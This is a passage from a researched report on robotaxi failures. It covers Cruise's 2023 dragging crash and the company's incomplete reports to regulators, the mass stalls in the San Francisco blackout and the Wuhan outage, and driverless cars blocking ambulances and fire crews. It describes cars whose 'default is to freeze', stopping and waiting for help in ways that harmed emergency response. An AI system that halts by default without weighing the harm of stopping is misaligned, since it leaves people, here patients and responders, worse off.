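The logs and video of the crash show that a manoeuvre designed to reduce risk can injure someone who would have been better off if the car had done nothing. They do not show how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging, because she had already been hit by two cars and run over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi stopped, which supports Koopman's view.

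One crash is also a poor guide to how often such crashes would happen. Cruise had driven just over five million miles, and one event in that distance is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

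Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and kept the fleet running. That was a fair description of the odds for a small fleet. But a fleet running Cruise's software could be expected to have between two and 22 such collisions over 221 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet had driven by March 2026.

The crash also cannot show that staying put is better on average than pulling over. That would require counting how many times robotaxis pulled over after a collision and how often doing so prevented a second one. NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise on how its cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. *ODI Resume* (2025), the note that closed the investigation, lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, but gives no such count of pull-overs.

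### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Company staff met federal, state and city officials that day, planning to play a 45-second video and answer questions but not to raise the dragging themselves. Internet problems disrupted the video in the meeting with NHTSA and, according to Cruise, in the meeting with the DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV maintained that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. City transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video clearly and asked why the car had moved again.

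NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the pull-over and the dragging, even though the instructions asked for details of what happened after the crash. Anyone relying on those reports would have counted the crash as an ordinary collision caused by another driver.

Technical language also obscured the dragging. On 19 October, Cruise wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by leaving the lane. Cruise sent the video with this description, which was accurate but did not mention that a woman was under the car.

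On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge how safe they were. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Smith (2024) points out that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings against the company, such as the side-impact error and the unused camera images, therefore deserve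 more trust than the finding about intent.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024, Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle the case over its incomplete disclosures. It also offered to report more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions, which could have helped show how often pulling over causes harm. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

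## Fleets that stopped together: San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026

Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the crash in October 2023, when only one car needed help. Since then, large numbers of robotaxis have twice stopped in one city on the same evening, and help took far longer to reach some of them. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut led Waymo's cars to send more requests for help than the company's staff could handle. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, stopped after what police called a system failure.

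### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo at first declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, it gave figures and a timeline to the commission (Waymo, 2026).

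Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes the car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits at the junction for an answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

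A car waiting for such an answer can still drive, so under the ISO standard its stop is probably a temporary halt rather than a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). If so, the standard's guidance on choosing a good place to stop would not apply, even if the car stood in traffic for half an hour.

The city's account comes mainly from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the emergency, fire and police departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's chief executive.

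| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them for several hours without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
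| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on the same street |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and tells its cars to park or return |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most of its reports about robotaxis |
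| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

### 1,593 stops, but not 1,593 cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm and had 1,593 stoppage events. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help.

The second number counts stops, though people often read it as a count of cars. SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, made this mistake when it described a city hearing on the blackout and wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. At most 829 can have stalled in that area. The average was about 1.9 stops per car, but some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

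More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's staff or others retrieved the rest by hand, including some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. SFMTA took the percentage to mean up to 64 retrievals, while SFCTA reported at least 63. If both were counting the same stops as Waymo, the number must be 63, because 64 would put the share that drove on just below 96%.

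The total also includes stops that had little to do with dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a crowded merge. Waymo added that, without an expert reviewing each stop, it could not be certain that every car had needed help. But the count leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

The biggest gap in the data is how long each car stopped. A three-minute wait and a 50-minute wait each count as one event that ended with the car driving on. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

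Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 per 100 crossings, and the true figure must be lower, so the cars handled most of these junctions well. Jams still formed because a car that waits ten minutes at one junction blocks the street.

### What the city recorded

SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Callers to 311, the city's non-emergency line, reported 32 of them. A fifth of the incidents involved emergency services, and a quarter involved more than one robotaxi. In seven incidents, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes.

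Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. When the ambulance met the stopped car, staff called Waymo at 5:28 pm, then called again at 5:55 pm to ask when someone would come.

Waymo might have anticipated this from an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company that time, too.

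Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency services moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city's figure is probably closer, since its staff moved the cars, but it may also be too low because firefighters and police had more urgent work that evening than reporting every case.

SFMTA did not blame the cars for all of the disruption. City staff keep records to run emergency services, not to measure the effects of robotaxis, and the outage would have caused traffic jams even without the cars. Calls to 911 were about 43% above average and calls to the fire department 58% above, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars. The ambulance delay is stronger evidence than the rise from six incidents to 42 because staff recorded which car caused it, but the city did not report how the delay affected the patient.

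### Why waiting for help fails when many cars ask at once

Remote assistance depends on cars needing help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute, independently of the others. On average, eight cars will request help each minute, and more than 20 will do so in only about one minute in 10,000. A company with enough staff for 20 requests a minute would therefore almost never keep a car waiting. In a blackout, the requests are not independent, because hundreds of cars meet the same problem within an hour. A company can therefore learn very little from its response times on ordinary days about how long its cars would wait in a blackout.

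In an invented example of how quickly waits can grow, ten assistants each take an average of one minute to handle a request, so together they can handle ten a minute. Requests arrive at random, and the assistants answer them in order.

| Invented figures: requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 40 seconds |
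| 9.5 | 95% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 15 | 100% | Keeps growing: 15 minutes after half an hour, 30 minutes after an hour |

At 15 requests a minute, the number of waiting cars grows by five every minute, and after an hour 300 cars are standing in the road. If the company then suspends its service and requests fall to six a minute, the assistants clear four more requests each minute than arrive, so the backlog takes another 75 minutes to disappear. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, though evening traffic could also have contributed.

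The example leaves out three effects. A waiting car does not usually send a second request, and this would limit the queue. But assistants may need longer to understand a junction full of stranded traffic, which would lengthen it. If their average time per request rises from one minute to a minute and a half, ten assistants can handle only 6.7 requests a minute, so they would fall behind at nine a minute, a rate they could manage before. Waiting cars can also lengthen the queue by blocking other cars, which then need help too.

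Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). These figures date from early 2026, so the number on duty during the blackout may have been different. If all 70 had worked only on the blackout and all 829 cars in the area had requested help at once, each agent would have had about 12 cars.

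The 70 include a US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and emergency services. Only this team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only some of the 70 were therefore in the best position to clear a path for an ambulance.

It is hard to say whether 70 agents are enough on a normal day, because that depends on how often the cars request help. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. If one ride in four led to a one-minute request, only about ten agents would be busy at a time, but if every ride led to two such requests, about 80 would be needed. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven American companies it covered refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

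### Which car to help first

Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith offered some explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he labelled as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo might also have a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could lengthen delays even more than a staff shortage would. Smith cited the jams as support for his proposed limit on what counts as a minimal risk condition (MRC).

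Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the last explanation best. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, so the links and the advice must have worked for most cars eventually. The published figures don't show whether Waymo handled requests in a poor order or had too many of them.

Smith also noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand in a line and the front one was the last to ask for help, staff who answer requests in order will approve four cars that cannot move before they reach the one blocking them. Avoiding this requires looking at the whole street rather than treating every car as a separate case. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation, describes such clusters that evening, with six Waymo cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking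 a road at Alamo Square.

The dispatchers knew which cars were in the way of ambulances and fire engines, but they were also waiting in a queue, on the hotline, so Waymo could not make full use of this information. A car holding up an ambulance can do far more harm per minute than one on an empty side street, so handling the most urgent cases first could have reduced the total harm considerably without extra staff.

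### Waymo's fixes

Waymo has set up alerts that warn staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, if such an alert had led the company to suspend service after ten minutes instead of an hour, the backlog would have reached only 50 cars and cleared in about 12 minutes.

Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout. Its director of product management said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If this cut the requests in the example by two thirds, from 15 a minute to five, no backlog would form.

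This need not make the cars reckless. When a signal looks dark, either it is out or the car has failed to see a light, perhaps because of glare. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is out, and that the car mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. A signal that looks dark then has about a 50% chance of being out, so it makes sense for the car to ask a human. In a blackout that has put out 90% of the signals, the chance rises to about 99.99%, and a human check adds almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds for a wide range of values.

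The benefit depends on keeping the map up to date. If power returns to 90% of the signals while the region is still marked, about one in 110 of those that look dark will be working. At one of these, a car facing a red light could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and pull out in front of traffic that has a green light.

At the March hearing Waymo apologised for the disruption. SFCTA reports that the company said it had trained its hotline staff further and was creating a way to prioritise urgent problems, but would not say when it would be able to respond faster. The city wants the state to require emergency plans from every robotaxi company, with requirements that increase with fleet size. It has also asked for joint exercises and for data on where stoppages happen and how long they last.

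Waymo's cars have been stuck in large numbers since then, but for other reasons. Dozens were stranded near the Presidio in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. In November several more stalled on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

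Neither event tested the blackout fix, because neither involved dark signals across a large area. The dead batteries do point to a limit of that fix, since better information can shorten the queue for remote staff but not the one for tow trucks. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from some large events, which avoids the problem but leaves those events without the service.

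### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan started receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the road. Videos showed the cars on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Some had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*).

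Police put the number of cars at more than 100. Later reports range from 80 to about 200.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger named Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and after about 30 minutes the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". His trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* (2026), describing what appears to be the same trip, reports that lorries were speeding past on both sides and that the car eventually drove itself to the shoulder. He still didn't dare to get out because he had nowhere to walk to, and left only when police and a company driver arrived at about 11 pm.

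Another passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, and a screen showed a message to stay inside with his seat belt on because staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button, got through and left by the door, which opened normally. The stop was an annoyance for him but potentially deadly for Lu, mainly because of the roads they were on.

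Several cars were reportedly in rear-end collisions, though police said nobody was injured. The lack of injuries does not show that the stops were safe, because at the crude rate estimated from the English motorway figures, 100 stops would cause no deaths or serious injuries about 96% of the time.

### What caused it

Police attributed the outage to a system failure, based on a preliminary inquiry. Baidu gave Reuters no immediate comment for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Outsiders have offered two main explanations.

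One possible explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars stopped together. An anonymous industry source suggested that something had triggered an automatic safety check, which is compatible with Zhu's view. 凤凰网's July column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the lost connection as fact but gives no source.

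The other explanation is that Baidu's engineers told the cars to stop. The car news site Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source, who said the engineers wanted the vehicles to collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* gives the same account, based partly on reporting by Nikkei Asia, but describes it as the official investigation's preliminary finding. It adds that investigators expected to finish their final report by the end of May.

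Both explanations fit what is known. If Lu's car drove to the shoulder by itself, its steering and sensors were still working, which makes an onboard fault less likely. A broken network could explain the failed calls, but so could a call centre overwhelmed by a hundred passengers ringing at once.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its inquiry but has not yet done so. As of early September, Baidu had not explained the cause or said what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Without that explanation, other companies cannot tell whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

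### China's pause on new permits

The Chinese government reacted more forcefully than California's regulators had. In April it stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to other cities. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Officials told local governments to review the safety of local fleets.

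The pause lasted about three months. Officials finished the review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the Chinese company Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. By late October the carmaker Xpeng had a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

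Baidu returned to Wuhan more cautiously. Residents saw its cars from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could book rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler roads, and one user there waited a long time without getting a car. This limited service lowers the risk if the cars stop again, since fewer are likely to be in the middle of fast or crowded roads.

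The permits have resumed without a public explanation of why the cars stopped. The review may have found and fixed the cause, but outsiders cannot check.

### Doubt at each junction and a shared failure

The two outages look similar from the pavement but call for different remedies.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each car's doubt about the dark signal in front of it | A failure in something the cars shared, or a command sent to them |
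| How the stops spread | Over several hours, as cars reached more junctions | Apparently many cars within a short time |
| Typical place | City junctions | Included elevated roads with fast traffic |
| Who had to resolve it | Remote assistants, with staff or firefighters moving some cars | Police and company staff on the spot, in at least some cases |
| Main known harm | Delays to emergency services, buses and other traffic | Passengers stuck for up to two hours, and reported collisions |
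| What would have helped | Fewer requests, faster answers and help for the most urgent cars first | A way for each car to leave traffic without outside help |

More remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they would have made little difference in Wuhan if the cars there had lost contact with the company. Giving cars information about a regional power cut would also not help them handle a broken data link.

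In both cities, cars that were close to fail-safe individually were much less so as a fleet. One car waiting at a junction for 20 seconds does very little harm, but when hundreds of cars follow the same rule, the wait grows and the total harm rises faster than the number of cars. Engineers who test one vehicle at a time will not find this problem.

One remedy is to limit how long a car may wait for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that if remote staff do not respond, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Several robotaxi companies gave similar assurances about lost or slow connections. Markey's office noted that these assurances assume the car can find a safe place without advice. A car may be able to do so on a motorway with a wide shoulder, but one that is unsure how to proceed at a junction might have to cross it before it can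 park.

China now appears to require something similar. According to the July column on Wuhan, the final draft of the country's mandatory standard for automated driving requires a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This rule addresses the Wuhan failure if a lost connection caused it, but it would not necessarily stop a fleet from obeying a mistaken command from its own engineers. To guard against that, a company could send commands to a few cars at a time, or have each car check that it is out of traffic before it stops.

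An earthquake could cause both problems at once by knocking out traffic signals and radio links and blocking roads. Koopman told Reuters that, after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and the engineer Missy Cummings called for backup remote operations (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). A backup centre would help if the main one lost power, but not if the cars couldn't reach either centre.

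Hundreds of cars pulling over by themselves could also cause problems. During the blackout, a widely shared video showed Waymo cars crowding the street outside one of the company's depots. SFMTA worries about evacuation routes, where even parked cars could take up space that buses and fire engines need. Operators would have to program the cars in advance with the streets to keep clear, because they may have no way to reach the cars after an earthquake.

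## Stopped robotaxis at emergency scenes

A single stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance, even when the rest of the fleet is running normally. An emergency scene gives a car several reasons at once to stop and ask for remote assistance. Fire engines park across lanes, hoses and flares change the layout of the road, and officers wave drivers through red lights. The car may also be stuck between a closed road ahead and an ambulance close behind.

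Hand signals are a particular problem. Tandon and colleagues cite an image-recognition system that identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and smoke, bad weather or a parked vehicle could make real gestures much harder to recognize. The car also has to determine whether the person waving has authority to direct traffic. If it obeyed everyone, a prankster could send it through a red light, but it may not move at all if it waits until it is certain.

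Stopping can protect the car's occupants, if it has any, and the people around it, but it can shift the harm to a patient or a fire crew. Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, said a fire can double in size in one minute (Mission Local, 2023). At that rate, a fire would quadruple in size during a two-minute delay, so each minute of delay to a fire crew can do far more harm than a minute in an ordinary traffic jam.

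A stopped car can also interfere with the rescue. In October 2025 a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin, Texas, and backed over a hose, according to the Austin Chronicle. The car got stuck once the hose filled with pressurised water.

### The Austin shooting of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route.

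A bystander's video shows the car inching forward without clearing the street. A police officer pulled up behind it, talked to Waymo through the car's speaker, then got in and drove it into a parking garage. This took about a minute and a half from the officer's arrival, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The car had stopped before the officer arrived, so it blocked the street for somewhat longer than that.

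According to *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo told CBS News that the car immediately began a U-turn to get out of the way and that the officer helped. If so, the car detected the problem and chose a reasonable response, but carried it out too slowly.

The ambulance service confirmed that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but said this had no significant effect on patient care (Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Its chief, Robert Luckritz, told reporters that the first crews arrived within 57 seconds and that more than 20 units responded, according to Fox News. The victims therefore did not depend on the blocked ambulance for first help. But the 57-second figure does not show how long that ambulance was delayed, and the same delay could matter much more to a patient waiting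 for the only ambulance nearby.

A second blockage that night received less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were queuing at a nearby junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police waved the cars on for several minutes, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials said at a hearing in April that patient care had not suffered, but they were referring only to the stop on Nueces Street.

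The cars probably should not have been there. Austin expects robotaxi companies to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from a major emergency by setting up a geofence, a virtual boundary on the cars' maps. Council member Paige Ellis said the area was closed to the cars about half an hour after dispatchers requested it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. An ambulance commander said the closed area was much smaller than expected. A geofence in place by 2:06 am could have kept the first car away from the ambulance without the car having to understand the scene.

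Waymo did not attend the hearing. It said it had given officials a confidential account of the night and would improve its emergency procedures, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

### San Francisco's reports since 2022

San Francisco's firefighters have been writing reports about driverless cars since 2022. One report describes a fire engine crew who encountered a Cruise car on their way to a fire under a freeway at about 4 am on 6 June 2022. The crew called this "a potentially unsafe situation" (San Francisco Fire Department).

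By August 2023 the department had about 55 reports of driverless cars entering fire and emergency scenes, most of them written since May, according to Mission Local. Crews had filed these reports on a form called "Unusual Occurrence" until June, when the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Cruise and Waymo were both expanding at the time, which probably explains much of the increase. Crews may also have become more likely to write reports as the problem got more attention.

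The true number of incidents was almost certainly higher. An official wrote on one April report that many more were going unreported. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, so the department had to rely on what firefighters, bus drivers and members of the public noticed. The number of reports is also a poor measure of severity. Firefighters spent half an hour dealing with one car, while other incidents may have taken only seconds.

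Fire department figures given to the San Francisco Chronicle showed fewer obstructions by early 2024, according to The Verge's summary, *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*. Cruise had grounded its fleet after the October 2023 crash, so fewer robotaxis were on the road. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the remaining cars had improved.

In 2026, the city's emergency officials told NHTSA that some of the earlier improvements were being lost. The new fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said Waymos were frequently blocking fire stations, which his department had not seen for a few years, and that "their default is to freeze". WIRED reported these remarks in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Waymo's fleet had grown a lot since 2023, so blockages could have become more common even if each car had become better at avoiding them. To find out whether the cars themselves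 had become worse, the city would need to know how often robotaxis encounter emergency vehicles and how many of those encounters go wrong.

Austin's records have similar limits. Its public dashboard listed 248 incidents between 2023 and April 2026, but these include collisions, near misses and ordinary traffic obstructions as well as problems at emergency scenes. The city does not independently verify the reports.

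### Sorting the known incidents

Tandon and colleagues compiled 11 entries from news reports, a state legislative hearing and official filings, and sorted them by which part of the driving system seemed to have failed. Perception is how the car detects and recognises what is around it, planning is how it chooses what to do, and control is how it carries out the plan. Perception appears five times, planning six and control seven, which adds up to more than 11 because seven entries have two labels.

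Incidents in which cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires count as perception failures. The 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach counts as a control failure. The Austin ambulance case counts as both a perception and a planning failure. For that case, Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars yield to people with authority, plan around emergency corridors and give responders a way to communicate with them.

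The labels are educated guesses, because public accounts usually show where a car stopped but not why. If Waymo's account of the U-turn is correct, the Austin car may have detected the blockage and planned a way out, and its main problem may have been completing the manoeuvre in time. Waymo's logs could confirm whether this happened. The cause matters because better gesture recognition would not help a car that has already planned to move but has no room to turn.

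The list also cannot show how often stops go wrong. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing in April 2024, and one concerns a delivery robot, not a car. Another covers repeated stops in traffic lanes, so the list does not count each event separately. Tandon and colleagues call the list a small sample and note that no central reporting system exists. They say they aimed to make it representative, but they cannot check whether it is without knowing about the incidents they missed.

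To calculate a rate, researchers would need a complete count of blockages and the number of times robotaxis encountered emergency vehicles. Eleven blockages would be a rate of 1.1% in 1,000 encounters but 0.011% in 100,000. Successful stops are also missing, since a car that pulls over and lets a fire engine pass is unlikely to make the news. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a list of known failures whether stopping does more harm than good overall, but engineers can use the list to find realistic situations to test.

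### NHTSA's letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergencies were rare "edge cases".

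In the letter, NHTSA told companies to focus resources on the problem immediately. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions and would continue to use its enforcement powers against companies that ignored significant safety concerns. But the letter named no company and set no performance standard, as Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*. It also did not give the number of incidents, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how common the problem is.

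Waymo declined to comment on the letter, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). A week after sending it, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation. The agency asked to hear solutions in meetings, so the letter did not commit companies to publishing their answers. On 30 July, NHTSA announced that it would collect public comments for new federal guidance on subjects including emergency responders and remote assistance.

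### California's time limits

California has set firmer requirements under a state law known as AB 1777. Companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, according to Machine Herald (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the DMV. These provisions all took effect in July 2026.

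Earlier incidents show how much difference the limits could make, although Austin is outside California and its case is only a comparison.

| Step | Time in an earlier incident | California's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company answers the call | Up to 53 minutes on hold in the San Francisco blackout | 30 seconds |
| Company closes the area to its cars | About half an hour after the Austin shooting | 2 minutes to direct the fleet |
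| Someone moves a stuck car | More than 8 minutes to switch one car to manual mode in San Francisco | Neither limit applies |

The eight-minute case comes from a fire department report quoted by SFist (2025). A company could meet both of California's limits and still leave a car in front of an ambulance for eight minutes. The two-minute limit may do more good than the 30-second one, because it can keep cars out before they get stuck. But it depends on dispatchers sending a request early, while they are also handling the emergency.

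The stops are still hard to count. A blockage like the one on Nueces Street could fall below California's 120-second threshold for a stoppage event if an officer moved the car quickly, even though it had forced an ambulance to turn back.

A bill in the US Congress would introduce similar limits nationwide. Fischer reports that it would require companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and to comply within two minutes with orders to avoid an area. These orders could last up to 72 hours. Companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties. In San Francisco, a city supervisor has proposed fines for driverless cars that impede emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

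### Training and manual override

The companies have partly focused on training responders to deal with their cars. Waymo said its online programme had helped train 1,000 first responders in San Francisco, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The training seems to have helped in Austin, where the ambulance service said the officer had followed an established procedure. Otherwise, the car might have blocked Nueces Street for much longer.

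But training gives responders another job during an emergency. San Francisco's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied that responders had asked to be able to drive its cars manually and that it did not want this to become the usual solution. Smith argues that responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the companies, and he thinks this contribution deserves more recognition.

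TechCrunch found at least six emergencies in which responders had to move Waymos out of traffic, according to *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. In one, near Redwood City, Waymo's remote staff could not free a car caught in traffic around a fire, and an employee asked for officers to drive it away. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews, according to *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026).

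Manual override also requires controls that a person can use. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* asks how responders would move vehicles without brake pedals or similar controls. Zoox's robotaxis have neither pedals nor a steering wheel, and in July 2026 NHTSA allowed the company to deploy up to 2,500 of them a year for two years. If one gets stuck, responders will depend much more on the company's remote staff or a tow truck.

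### Does a lower crash rate answer the complaint?

Companies also point to their crash records. Waymo's data show 92% fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers would have had, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026). Crash data do not include patients who get worse because an ambulance arrives late, so a company with an excellent crash record could still cause this kind of harm.

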